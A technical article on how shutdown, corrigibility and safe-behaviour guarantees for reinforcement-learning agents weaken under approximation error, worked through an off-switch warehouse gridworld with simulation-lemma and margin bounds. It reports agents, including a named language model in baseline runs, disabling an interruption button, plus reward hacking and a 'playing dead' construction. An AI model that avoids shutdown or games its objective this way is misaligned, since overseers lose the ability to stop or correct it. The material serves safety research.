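# How safety guarantees for learning agents hold up under approximation error

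## What a guarantee about a learning agent says, and where approximation enters

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions, observes the results, and adjusts its later choices to earn more reward. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies such agents, has many theorems about them. AI safety researchers have added proofs that an agent will accept shutdown, stay close to trusted behaviour, or avoid irreversible mistakes. A safety guarantee is a proven statement of this kind that holds under stated assumptions.

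Proofs of safety guarantees typically assume that the agent has the right model of its environment, finds the best plan in that model and starts from the right beliefs. Real agents meet none of these assumptions, because their models come from limited data, their planners stop early, and their designers often choose starting beliefs for convenience. Approximation error is the gap between the model, plan or beliefs that a theorem assumes and those the agent uses. Some guarantees weaken gradually as this gap grows, and others fail however small it is.

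*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a guarantee as requiring a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that connects the two. The guarantee may be a proof that the system always meets the specification, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computation grows. In every case, it holds relative to the world model. As *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) states, "any mathematical proof is a proof inside a model only". Engineers can make the model more realistic, or build the machine and its surroundings to stay close to the model. Either way, they need to know how close the match must be.

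### An agent beside an off switch

The example used throughout comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of test environments on small grids. A robot has to cross a warehouse to a goal tile. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. The direct route crosses a tile where, half the time, an interruption freezes the robot for the rest of the episode while it keeps losing a point per step. A button elsewhere disables the interruption, but reaching it requires a detour. In the version that Gallego (2026) ran with language models in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, the direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42 if no interruption comes. The route via the button takes 12 steps and scores 38.

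The formal object here is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In the warehouse a state records the robot's tile and whether the interruption still works, and the actions are the four moves. A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, possibly at random. Its value from state $s$ is the expected sum of discounted future rewards:

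$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. The warehouse has no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), but the total reward is still finite because every episode ends.

The direct route is then worth $0.5 \times 42 + 0.5 \times (-100) = -29$, and the detour is worth 38 for certain. The optimal policy, the one with the highest value $V^*$, presses the button. An $\varepsilon$-optimal policy has a value within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*$. Since leaving the button alone lowers the value by at least 67 points, a policy within 1 point of optimal leaves it alone in at most 1 run in 67.

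Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, so they scored agents on a hidden measure that counts only the uninterrupted episodes. On that measure the direct route scores 42 and the button route scores 38. Gallego reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, took the button route under all three baseline methods, none of which gave it safety feedback. When it received a one-bit warning after each step onto the button, it found the 8-step route.

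### Four kinds of guarantee

A loss guarantee bounds how much value the agent loses relative to an optimal policy, $V^* - V^\pi \le \varepsilon$. A probability guarantee bounds the chance of a bad event. For example, the robot disables its off switch in at most 1% of runs. Under a choice guarantee, the agent takes a given action in a given state. Under an incentive guarantee, the best plan that includes some conduct X scores no higher on the agent's objective than the best plan without it.

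In the warehouse, a policy with zero loss under the raw reward presses the button in every run, so even a guarantee of zero loss does not protect the switch. A robot that stands still for 100 steps never touches the button, but it scores $-100$.

The difference between what an agent does and what it has an incentive to do is easier to miss. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models on text versions of the gridworlds. In the off-switch environment, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden safety measure, against $-17.77$ for GPT-5-mini. Qwen's reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect, walked into it and, once frozen, concluded that the item "must have been picked up". It made the safe choice because it misread the map, and a model with the same objective that read the map correctly might well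 have pressed the button. Conversely, an agent with no incentive to press a button may still press it if pressing and not pressing score the same and nothing breaks the tie.

The literature often confuses conditions on an agent's incentives with conditions on its choices. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates five conditions for corrigibility, an agent's openness to correction and shutdown, from earlier work by Soares and colleagues. One is titled "No shutdown-prevention incentives", but its text restricts the agent's choices by forbidding it to stop humans from pressing the shutdown button. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for a third kind of guarantee, that the agent "cannot tamper with" the mechanisms for stopping it, and advises developers to place those mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning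 loop. This guarantee concerns the mechanisms and does not constrain the agent's incentives.

Even a good guarantee about the probability of error needs a separate argument about how much damage errors can cause. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) accepts that a deployed system will err at some rate $\varepsilon$ and assumes that every error has the worst possible outcome. Its case for deployment then depends on the claim that the system's available actions cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in a small number of steps. If a single step can cause such an outcome, a low error rate gives much less assurance of safety.

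### Where the errors come in

Approximation error most obviously enters through the transition model. Suppose the robot believes that the interruption comes with probability $p$. It then estimates that the direct route is worth $42 - 142p$, which beats the 38 it gets from pressing the button only when $p$ is below about 2.8%. The true probability is 50%. A robot that estimated 2% would leave the button alone and look safe to an observer, but only because its model was badly wrong. With better data, it would press the button.

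Errors also enter through the reward, which designers write by hand or fit to human judgements, and through the planner, which may miss the best plan. In Nayebi's theorems, the model error is the largest difference, over all histories, between the learned objective and the true one, and the control error is the difference in value between the best plan and the one the planner chooses.

A Bayesian agent, which holds probabilities over possible environments and updates them on evidence, also has a prior, its beliefs before any evidence arrives. In the warehouse, priors that average 2% and 4% for $p$ produce opposite first runs. Some shutdown results depend directly on the prior. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot may act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide, and it has a reason to wait partly because it is uncertain about what the human wants. *The AI off-switch problem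 as a signalling game* (2025) treats the prior as common knowledge between robot and human, notes that this is unlikely in real applications, and leaves open how the results depend on it.

The last place approximation enters is the base distribution, the trusted and often human behaviour that some designs keep an agent close to, because designers have to learn it from records. Suppose warehouse staff press the button in 1 run out of 10,000, and the learned imitation assigns this a probability of 1 in 1,000. The two rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point but also by a factor of ten, and which difference matters depends on the theorem.

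Real systems have more than five places where approximation can enter. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) traces errors through observation, memory, dynamics, evaluation, execution and feedback, and warns that they can persist through later updates. Yu starts from the premise that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, and part of the reason is how accuracy is measured.

Uniform error is the largest error over all cases. Average error is the mean over cases from some distribution, usually the training data. Suppose a learned reward for the warehouse is exact everywhere except on the button tile, where it is 10 points too high, and that this tile makes up 1 in 10,000 recorded steps. The average error is 0.001 and the mean squared error is 0.01, both small, but the uniform error is 10. Suppose the designers have also arranged that the robot loses no reward when interrupted,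 so that leaving the button alone is truly worth 42 and pressing it 38. Under the learned reward, pressing is worth 48, so the robot presses the button every time.

Theorems mostly assume a uniform error bound. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) bounds the error in value that results from an error in the model, and its condition on the model must hold for every state and every policy. Nayebi's abstract describes objectives "learned to mean-squared error $\varepsilon$", but his theorems require a bound on the maximum error over histories, which ordinary training does not provide.

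A guarantee can start from average error, but it must then include a conversion factor. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) uses the concentrability coefficient, the largest factor by which mean squared error can grow between the data and the states the agent's own policy visits. In the warehouse, the robot that heads for the button spends 1 step in 12 on the faulty tile, compared with 1 in 10,000 in the data, so its mean squared error is about 830 times the training figure.

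### Continuous and knife-edge guarantees

Suppose that when the approximation error is $\varepsilon$, a guarantee still permits a failure of size $f(\varepsilon)$, measured as lost value or the probability of a bad event. The guarantee is continuous if $f(\varepsilon)$ shrinks to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) states the corresponding property for value, which is that for every tolerance $\delta$ there is an $\varepsilon$ such that changing the transition probabilities by at most $\varepsilon$ in each state moves the value by at most $\delta$. For long-run average reward, the proof also requires that the set of possible transitions stays the same.

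The warehouse example has a continuous guarantee if an interrupted run is credited with the score it would have earned by continuing, which is one of the remedies that Leike and colleagues mention. A run in which the agent presses the button then scores at most 38 and any other run at most 42, so the value of a policy is at most $42 - 4\Pr(\text{press})$. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal therefore presses the button with probability at most $\varepsilon/4$. This bound is 2.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 100% at $\varepsilon = 4$, where it rules nothing out.

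The 4 in the denominator is the margin, the amount by which safe behaviour outscores unsafe behaviour in the agent's objective. If the agent misjudges each route by less than 2 points, it still ranks the routes correctly. Nayebi's result for a single round also divides error by margins. The failure probability is at most $C(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}})$, where $C$ is the sum of the reciprocals of three margins that the designer sets.

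Both bounds are linear, so halving the error halves the permitted failure. Some quantities are more sensitive to error. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study how long agents take to shut down. They note that the largest eigenvalue of a transition matrix, which they rely on, varies smoothly in general but only continuously where eigenvalues coincide. For example, suppose an agent in state A stays there with probability 0.5, moves to B with probability 0.4 and otherwise shuts down. In B it stays with probability 0.5 and otherwise shuts down. In the long run, its chance of still running is multiplied by about 0.5 each step. If the agent also has a 0.0001 chance of returning from B to A, that factor rises to about 0.506. The increase is about 60 times the size of the error because it grows with the square root of the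 error.

A quantity can also be continuous in only one direction. It is lower semicontinuous if a small change cannot make it drop far, though it may make it jump up, and upper semicontinuous in the reverse case. For a fixed policy that responds smoothly to its inputs, Gunter and colleagues prove that the probability of eventual shutdown is lower but not upper semicontinuous. For example, an agent that never shuts down has a shutdown probability of 0, but adding a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown at every step raises it to 1. Lower semicontinuity is the better direction for safety, because a small change cannot make eventual shutdown much less likely. The jump to 1 adds little safety, though, since the average wait for shutdown is a million steps.

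A knife-edge guarantee holds only when some quantity is exactly right. Suppose interrupted runs still receive the credit, and the robot can press the button in passing without taking extra steps. Pressing and not pressing now both score 42, so the robot has no incentive to press. If the credit falls short by a thousandth of a point, pressing becomes the unique best action. The proposal called utility indifference, which rewards an agent for shutdown with exactly what it expected to gain by continuing, faces this problem. Leike and colleagues note the same fragility in an agent that earns nothing once shut down, which gains by preventing shutdown or by seeking it "unless the future expected reward is exactly zero".

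Gunter and colleagues give an example, with no tie in it, where an arbitrarily small change to the environment breaks a safety guarantee. In the original environment, every near-optimal policy ends in a safe shutdown state that it cannot leave. They add a state that imitates shutdown almost perfectly, except that one action there gives a tiny reward and, with tiny probability, leads back to work. Then they redirect to it every transition that used to reach the real shutdown state. The altered environment can be made arbitrarily close to the original, by a standard measure that compares rewards and destinations, but no policy can shut down in it because nothing leads to the real shutdown state any more. They call this "playing dead". If a minimum distance separates the safe states from all others, a slightly weaker guarantee survives small enough changes. When policies within $\varepsilon$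 of optimal shut down within $N$ expected steps in the original environment, those within $\varepsilon/2$ of optimal do so within $N+1$ in the altered one.

### A steep cliff and a step

Continuity is a weak property, because it puts no limit on how small the error must be before the bound is informative. Nayebi's extension to many rounds shows how severe this problem can be. It requires each safety margin to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the weights on the agent's five objectives, with the last weight scaled by the size of the task reward. The weights decrease, so the sum is more than four times the fourth weight, while the smallest margin cannot exceed that fourth weight. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9, which describes an agent that gives little weight to anything after its next move. Even then, the bound includes a factor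 that grows exponentially with the number of rounds and is about 168,000 at $\gamma = 0.05$ and five rounds.

The bound by Gunter and colleagues on how fast the probability of shutdown can fall has the same difficulty. Its coefficient is about 10,100 for a policy that, in the long run, has a 1% chance per step of shutting down into a single safe state. Keeping the fall under one percentage point would require the error, summed over every transition in the environment, to be about one in a million. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be narrower than any reasonable control scheme could achieve.

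Jan Kulveit's essay *Continuity Assumptions*, about disagreements over AI progress, makes this point informally. Kulveit draws two cliffs. One is a step function, with nothing between its lower and upper levels. The other looks the same from a distance but passes through every height in between. If progress is like the second cliff, systems may be bad at deception before they are good at it, which gives people a chance to notice and stop. Kulveit adds that "continuity does not imply safety".

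One commenter asked what practical difference there would be between a jump and a 24-hour climb from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence. Another said the two become practically equivalent when the change happens faster than people can observe and respond. Kulveit answered that developers with a fast enough oversight loop could still slow down or halt.

For theorems, the dispute comes down to how precisely the designer can measure the quantities involved. Under the raw warehouse reward, the robot could instead choose between the two routes at random, with each 0.1-point lead in score multiplying the odds of the higher-scoring route by $e$, about 2.7. Its behaviour would then be a continuous but steep function of its estimate of the interruption probability: it would press the button in 1% of runs at an estimate of 2.5%, and in 98% at 3.1%. If the true probability is near this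 range, estimating it with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points takes about 3,000 observed runs. With 100 runs the standard error is 1.7 points, nearly three times the width of the range, so for the designer the continuous function is practically no better than a step.

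## How model errors become value errors

An agent that plans with a learned model estimates each policy's value in the model, but the policy's actual value depends on the real environment. The simulation lemma bounds the difference between the two values. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the first version because their learning algorithm had to determine when its model of the explored states was accurate enough for planning. The guarantee is continuous, so a small enough model error causes only a small value error. Guaranteeing safe behaviour also requires that unsafe behaviour make the agent do worse on its own objective.

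### The lemma and its proof

Take two MDPs with the same states, actions and discount factor. The true one has transition probabilities $P$ and rewards $R$, and the model has $\hat P$ and $\hat R$. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, so every value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Total variation measures how far apart two distributions are, as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose that in every state and under every action the total variation between the true and modelled next states is at most $\varepsilon_P$, and that the rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon_R$. Then for every policy $\pi$ and every state $s$,

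$$\left|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)\right| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof starts from the fact that the value of a state is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. Subtracting the model's version of this equation from the true one gives

$$V^\pi - \hat V^\pi = \underbrace{(R_\pi - \hat R_\pi)}_{\text{reward}} + \underbrace{\gamma (P_\pi - \hat P_\pi) V^\pi}_{\text{transition}} + \underbrace{\gamma \hat P_\pi (V^\pi - \hat V^\pi)}_{\text{continuation}}.$$

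The reward term is at most $\varepsilon_R$. The model misplaces at most $\varepsilon_P$ of the transition probability, and each unit moved between states changes the expected value by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the transition term is at most $\gamma\varepsilon_P/(1-\gamma)$. If $\Delta$ is the largest difference over all states, the continuation term is at most $\gamma\Delta$, because it is the same difference one step later. Then $\Delta \le \varepsilon_R + \gamma\varepsilon_P/(1-\gamma) + \gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma.

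With exact rewards, a discount factor of 0.99 and a total variation of 0.005 per step, the bound is $0.99 \times 0.005/0.01^2 = 49.5$. If a model puts half a percent of the probability on the wrong next states at each step, its estimate of a policy's value can therefore be off by about half the largest possible value. An error of 0.005 in the rewards would add only 0.5 to the bound.

In lecture slides for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, Jamieson gives the lemma for known rewards as an exact equation. In terms of state values, it is $V^\pi - \hat V^\pi = \gamma(I-\gamma\hat P_\pi)^{-1}(P_\pi - \hat P_\pi)V^\pi$. The inverse matrix counts the policy's discounted visits to each state in the model, so a transition error in a state that the policy hardly ever visits in the model contributes almost nothing to the value error.

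Kearns and Singh's condition was far stricter. They required the error in each transition probability to be at most on the order of $(\varepsilon/(NTG))^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the value error they tolerate, $N$ the number of states, $T$ the number of steps that matter and $G$ the largest return over those steps. For 100 states, a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerated error of 1 point out of 100, this is about $10^{-15}$, up to a constant, while the later version allows an error of about $2 \times 10^{-6}$. Kearns and Singh compared the probabilities of whole paths, which requires each transition probability to have a small relative error, and they had to treat paths through rare transitions separately. This was enough to show, as they intended, that learning time grows no faster than a polynomial.

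### Two runs that agree until they part

The bound of 49.5 is still too pessimistic. Its proof allows the model to misplace another half percent of the probability at every step, which adds up to 100% after 200 steps and 150% after 300, even though the model can't misplace more than 100%.

A coupling argument avoids the double counting. Ahmed and Khalil (2026) give one in *Memphis* for a simulated task in which a language model manages two workers. They run the real environment and its model side by side from the same start. While the two histories agree, the policy draws one action for both. The two next states are then drawn jointly, so that they coincide as often as their separate probabilities allow. The states differ with probability equal to the total variation distance between their distributions, here at most 0.005. Once they differ, the two runs continue independently. Each run alone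 still follows its own MDP, so the joint draws change neither value.

The histories still agree after $t$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon_P)^t$, which is 61% after 100 steps and 37% after 200. While they agree the two runs earn the same reward, and afterwards they differ by at most 1 per step. With exact rewards, the difference in value is therefore at most

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[1-(1-\varepsilon_P)^t\right] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_P)}.$$

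At the same numbers this is $100 - 66.9 = 33.1$. Lobel and Parr obtain the same bound by tracking how much probability the two processes still share. When they include reward errors, the numerator of their second fraction becomes $1-\varepsilon_R$. They state the transition error as the sum of absolute differences between probabilities, which is twice the total variation, so putting 0.005 into their formula without doubling it would give 19.8 instead of 33.1.

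The table compares the two bounds at $\gamma = 0.99$ with exact rewards, where no gap can exceed 100.

| Total variation per step | Classical bound | Coupling bound | Minimum chance of agreement after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 99% |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 90% |
| 0.005 | 49.5 | 33.1 | 61% |
| 0.02 | 198 | 66.4 | 13% |

For small errors the bounds nearly coincide, because the classical bound is the tangent to the tighter one at zero error. Under either bound, a value error below 1 point requires a model error of about one in ten thousand per step.

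Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to prove that no bound based only on the discount factor and the two error sizes can be tighter. In the true MDP, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its value is 100. In the model, each step has a 0.005 probability of moving the agent permanently to a state with reward 0, which lowers the value to 66.9. The model's trajectory diverges from the true one as fast as the error allows and then loses the full reward at every step, so the gap is exactly 33.1. The model error acts like an extra chance of the game ending. It lowers the effective discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.985 and the effective horizon from 100 steps to 67. A tighter bound requires more knowledge of the environment, such as which errors the agent will encounter.

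### Planning in the wrong model

The lemma compares one policy in two environments. An agent that plans in the model also chooses a different policy from the one it would choose with the true model. Suppose that the model's values are off by at most $d$ for every policy, and that the planner finds a policy $\pi$ within $e$ of the best in the model. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that is truly optimal. Then, from any starting state,

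$$V^{\pi} \;\ge\; \hat V^{\pi} - d \;\ge\; \hat V^{*} - e - d \;\ge\; \hat V^{\pi^*} - e - d \;\ge\; V^{\pi^*} - e - 2d.$$

The model may overestimate the chosen policy's value by up to $d$ and underestimate the value of the true environment's best policy by up to $d$. The planner may also choose a policy whose value in the model is up to $e$ below the model's optimum. The chosen policy is therefore $(e+2d)$-optimal in the true environment.

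The factor of two is necessary. In the version of the warehouse that credits interrupted runs, leaving the off switch alone is worth 42 and pressing the button is worth 38. A model that assigns 40 to both is off by 2 on each, and a planner that uses it and breaks the tie by pressing the button loses 4, twice the model's error.

For the model with an error of 0.005 per step, $2d$ is about 66. The guarantee is weak even for a perfect planner, because it allows a loss of up to 66 points out of 100.

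### Slack

Suppose every policy within $\varepsilon_0$ of optimal in the true environment is safe. An agent that plans in a close model follows a policy within $e + 2d$ of optimal, so it is safe whenever $e + 2d \le \varepsilon_0$, whichever policy the planner picks.

In the credited warehouse, suppose a policy counts as safe if it presses the button in at most 10% of runs. Pressing loses 4 points, so every policy within 0.4 of optimal is safe. If the planner's error is 0.1, the policy stays within that margin as long as the values are off by at most 0.15. For routes of at most 12 steps, the real and modelled runs differ with probability at most $12\varepsilon_P$, and a run that differs can change the score by up to 142 points, the distance from 42 to $-100$. The value error is then at most $1{,}704\,\varepsilon_P$, so to keep it under 0.15, the model can get at most about one step in 11,000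 wrong.

Designers can usually test policies only in the model. If they show there that every policy within $\varepsilon_0$ of optimal is safe, that result covers the agent's policy whenever $e \le \varepsilon_0$. But if safety depends on what happens, and not only on which actions the policy picks, a policy that is safe in the model may be unsafe in reality. The probability of a bad event within $H$ steps is a kind of value, and by the coupling argument it can shift by up to $1-(1-\varepsilon_P)^H$. At an error of 0.005 per step, a 1% risk in the model could be as high as 5.9% in reality over 10 steps, and 40% over 100.

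### Margin

In the warehouse the slack came from the 4 points that pressing the button costs, and the same reasoning works wherever failures have a price. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best value obtainable from state $s$, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ there and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose certain actions count as failures, and each costs at least $D$, meaning that $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a) \ge D$. Adding up these costs along a run gives an exact account of the lost value, because the intermediate values cancel:

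$$V^*(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right)\right].$$

No term is negative, since no action beats the best one, and every failure contributes at least $D$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{failure at step } t\}\right] \le \frac{V^*(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0)}{D}.$$

Without discounting, the left side is the expected number of failures, so the probability of any failure is at most the value loss divided by $D$. For an agent that plans in a wrong model, this bound is $(e+2d)/D$. Discounting weakens the bound for late failures because they reduce the discounted value less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound on failing within 100 steps is 2.7 times as large as without discounting, and the bound on failing within 500 steps is about 150 times as large.

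Even for early failures, the bound is useful only if the model is very accurate. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, the planner is perfect and each failure loses 10 of the possible 100 points. To keep the bound at 1%, the value error must be at most 0.05, so the model error can be at most about five in a million per step. With the earlier model error of 0.005, the formula gives a bound of 6.6, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

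$D$ has to measure the expected score an agent loses by making the choice that leads to the failure. Suppose an agent can take 10 points for certain or accept a gamble that scores 21 half the time and otherwise ends in an accident and scores 0. The gamble is worth 10.5 points on average, so the optimal policy accepts it and has an accident half the time, even though a run with an accident scores 21 points less than a run without one.

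Kearns and Singh use a related argument to get a lower bound on a probability. They compare the best policy overall with the best policy that stays among the states their algorithm knows well. If the policy that stays returns at least $\alpha$ less, and no path can return more than $G$, then the best overall policy must leave the known states with probability at least $\alpha/G$. They want this probability to be high because leaving lets the algorithm learn. The margin argument gives an upper bound because it divides by the smallest possible loss rather than the largest possible gain.

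### When the bad event costs nothing

If $D$ is zero, the margin argument gives no bound. Suppose the warehouse has two routes of 8 steps, and one of them runs over a cable that feeds a fire alarm. The reward counts only steps and the goal, so both routes score 42. A robot that cuts the cable in every run loses no value, and no improvement in its model or planner changes that. Because the routes tie, any model error that favours the cable route, however small, makes an exact planner take it every time.

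A very small penalty gives little protection. If cutting the cable lowers the score by 0.01 points, a robot that is within 0.01 points of optimal may still cut it in every run. If the bad event raises the score, as pressing the button does under the raw warehouse reward, more accurate planning makes it more likely.

The designer can create a margin by adding a penalty, as Nayebi's margins do for shutdown. With a penalty of 5 points for crossing the cable, the robot crosses it with probability at most $(e+2d)/5$. The value error $d$ must now also include any error in the penalty the robot uses. If the robot learns the penalty from examples and fails to recognise the cable in some lighting, the margin in its own objective disappears in that lighting, even though the designer specified a margin of 5. A penalty can also protect against a trap, a state from which the agent can never recover good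 outcomes, but only if the model gives the trap roughly the right probability.

### Learning simulators that keep the gap small

Each of these arguments needs a value for $d$, but ordinary training does not supply one, because it minimises average error while the lemma needs a uniform bound. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the common precaution of running the learned model for only a few steps at a time, often fewer than 10. By the coupling argument, an error of 0.005 per step allows a gap of about 0.2 points out of 10 over 10 steps, compared with 21 out of 100 over 100 steps. With short runs, the agent needs some other estimate of everything that happens later.

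Better average prediction may not improve decisions. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) construct a case where a model trained to make the data as likely as possible always picks the worse of two options. One option succeeds with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.3. Each attempt also produces ten irrelevant yes-or-no signals, which come up "yes" 10% of the time for the better option and 90% for the worse one. A model that fits a single rate per option to all eleven outcomes estimates success at 0.16 for the better option and 0.85 for the worse. The same model fitted to success alone chooses correctly.

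Lee and colleagues therefore train a model to predict which of two machine-learning programs will score higher, without predicting how either will run. On 12,438 held-out pairs it chose correctly 79.4% of the time, compared with 53–62% for general-purpose language models, though its training pairs came from the same 26 tasks. This makes it a useful filter for an agent that will run the chosen program anyway, but its accuracy is far below what a safety margin requires. Learning about an outcome this way also requires letting it happen.

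Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, target $d$ directly. They train the simulator to minimise the largest gap between real and simulated value over all policies of interest, by playing against an opponent that searches for the policy with the largest gap. This search takes a lot of computation, so they prove a bound that avoids it. When values change smoothly with the state, the gap is at most a constant times the best score of an agent whose reward is the simulator's error at each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning can train this agent, and it collects data where the simulator is worst.

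On five simulated control tasks, this method cut prediction error in sensitive regions, such as ground contacts and joint limits, by factors of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training. On a pendulum, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, but the error in the sensitive region fell by more than half. In a separate test, policies trained only in the learned simulator came close to the best achievable reward on all four tasks, while those trained in an ordinary simulator failed on three.

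These gains are substantial for performance, but the margin example above needs a model error a thousand times smaller than 0.005. Like the results that use a concentrability coefficient, the guarantee needs training data that cover the situations a policy visits, and Dann and colleagues call it void without that coverage. They address this by sending the agent where the simulator is least accurate. In their experiments, the "real" environment was a physics simulation, so a crash did no harm.

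Total variation is also a poor measure of model error for physical machines. If a robot arm stops at 1.000 metres and the model predicts 1.001, the real and predicted outcomes don't overlap, so the total variation is 1 and even the tight bound allows a gap of 99 out of 100. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a version of the lemma for deterministic dynamics that measures the error as a distance. This version holds only if $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi) < 1$, where $L_f$ is the most that one step can magnify a small difference in state or action, and $L_\pi$ is the most the policy's action can change per unit of change in state. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L_\pi = 1$, every step must shrink differences by nearly half. Systems in which small differences grow, such as a pole balanced on end, will often violate this condition, in which case the lemma gives no bound.

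Even one-step errors are hard to measure in a simulator of shops and people. Ahmed and Khalil built theirs from records of a real project in Cairo, where a language model directed two workers assembling desk lamps. Their bound multiplies the maximum score by the expected sum of one-step errors along the agent's real path, so an error counts only in situations the agent reaches. They divide the errors into three sources. Bias is the simulator's departure from the facts it was given, estimation error comes from having few observations, and coverage error arises in situations the workers never saw. For example, technicians missed a promised time in 3 of 5 cases, and estimating that rate to within 0.1 would take about 65 cases, or 13 similar projects. None of their checks measures coverage error. They do not estimate the one-step errors, so they say the bound gives no numerical guarantee. Bias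 can also favour the plan the agent chooses. In an early version, the agent taped light strips inside card tubes, a design it had never tested, and it worked every time in the simulator.

Even an accurate simulator goes out of date when the real system drifts. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, study this problem for a policy that is optimal in a simulator fitted to past data. If the drift is small, the loss compared with the best fixed policy is at most proportional to the drift per period, though it grows with time. But if the drift affects only an action that the policy never takes, the policy's data contain no sign of it, so refitting the simulator to those data does not help, and the loss grows with the square of the running time. For example, a shop that keeps placing the same order and selling out does not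 learn whether a larger order would also sell.

An agent can detect such a change only by trying the untried action, which loses value if nothing has changed and the action is worse. Parikh and colleagues set a budget for these trials and prove that it limits the loss if the system has not changed. But they compute the budget in the refitted simulator, which may give the wrong loss for these trials if the system has changed.

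## Why the best value changes smoothly while the chosen action jumps

A small error in a model changes each value only a little. But an agent that plans in the model takes the action with the highest value, and a small error can change which action that is. The old and new actions are nearly equal in value, so the agent loses little by switching, though its behaviour may change completely. An agent can avoid the jump by choosing actions at random, with better ones more likely, but then it gives up some value and takes every action some of the time, including harmful ones.

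### The maximum and the maximizer

Let $Q(a)$ be the true value of action $a$ and $\hat Q(a)$ the agent's estimate, and suppose that no estimate is off by more than $d$. Then for every action $a$,

$$\hat Q(a) \le Q(a) + d \le \max_b Q(b) + d, \quad\text{so}\quad \max_a \hat Q(a) \le \max_b Q(b) + d.$$

Swapping $Q$ and $\hat Q$ gives the same bound in the other direction, so the best value changes by at most $d$, however many actions there are.

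Suppose an agent has two actions, worth 1.00 and 0.99. An error of 0.01 can lower the first estimate to 0.99 and raise the second to 1.00. The highest estimate is still 1.00, but the agent now takes the second action. By its own objective, it loses only 0.01. But if the second action also cuts the fire alarm cable, and the objective ignores this, the agent has gone from never cutting the cable to always cutting it.

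Claude Berge proved a general version of this, the maximum theorem. If an agent's score depends continuously on its action and on some parameter, such as the estimated chance of an interruption, and the available actions form a closed and bounded set that changes continuously with the parameter, then the best score is a continuous function of the parameter. After a small enough change in the parameter, every best action is close to an old best action, but some of the old ones may no longer be best.

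In the warehouse with the raw reward, the best score falls smoothly from 42 to 38 as the robot's estimate of the interruption probability rises to about 2.8%, then stays at 38. The two routes tie at about 2.8%, where the best choice switches from the direct route to the button route.

If there are finitely many actions and every best action in the exact model is safe, then every best action is still safe after a small enough error. But if a safe and an unsafe action tie for best, as they are designed to under utility indifference, even a tiny error can make the unsafe action the only best one.

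The theorem also requires that the set of actions change continuously. Suppose a software update lets the warehouse robot press the button by radio, without the detour. Its best score jumps from 38 to 42 because the new option is not close to any earlier one.

### The action gap

The action gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest action values. If the agent misjudges every action by less than half the gap, its choice can't change. In the example with 1.00 and 0.99, the gap is 0.01, so the agent can tolerate errors below 0.005.

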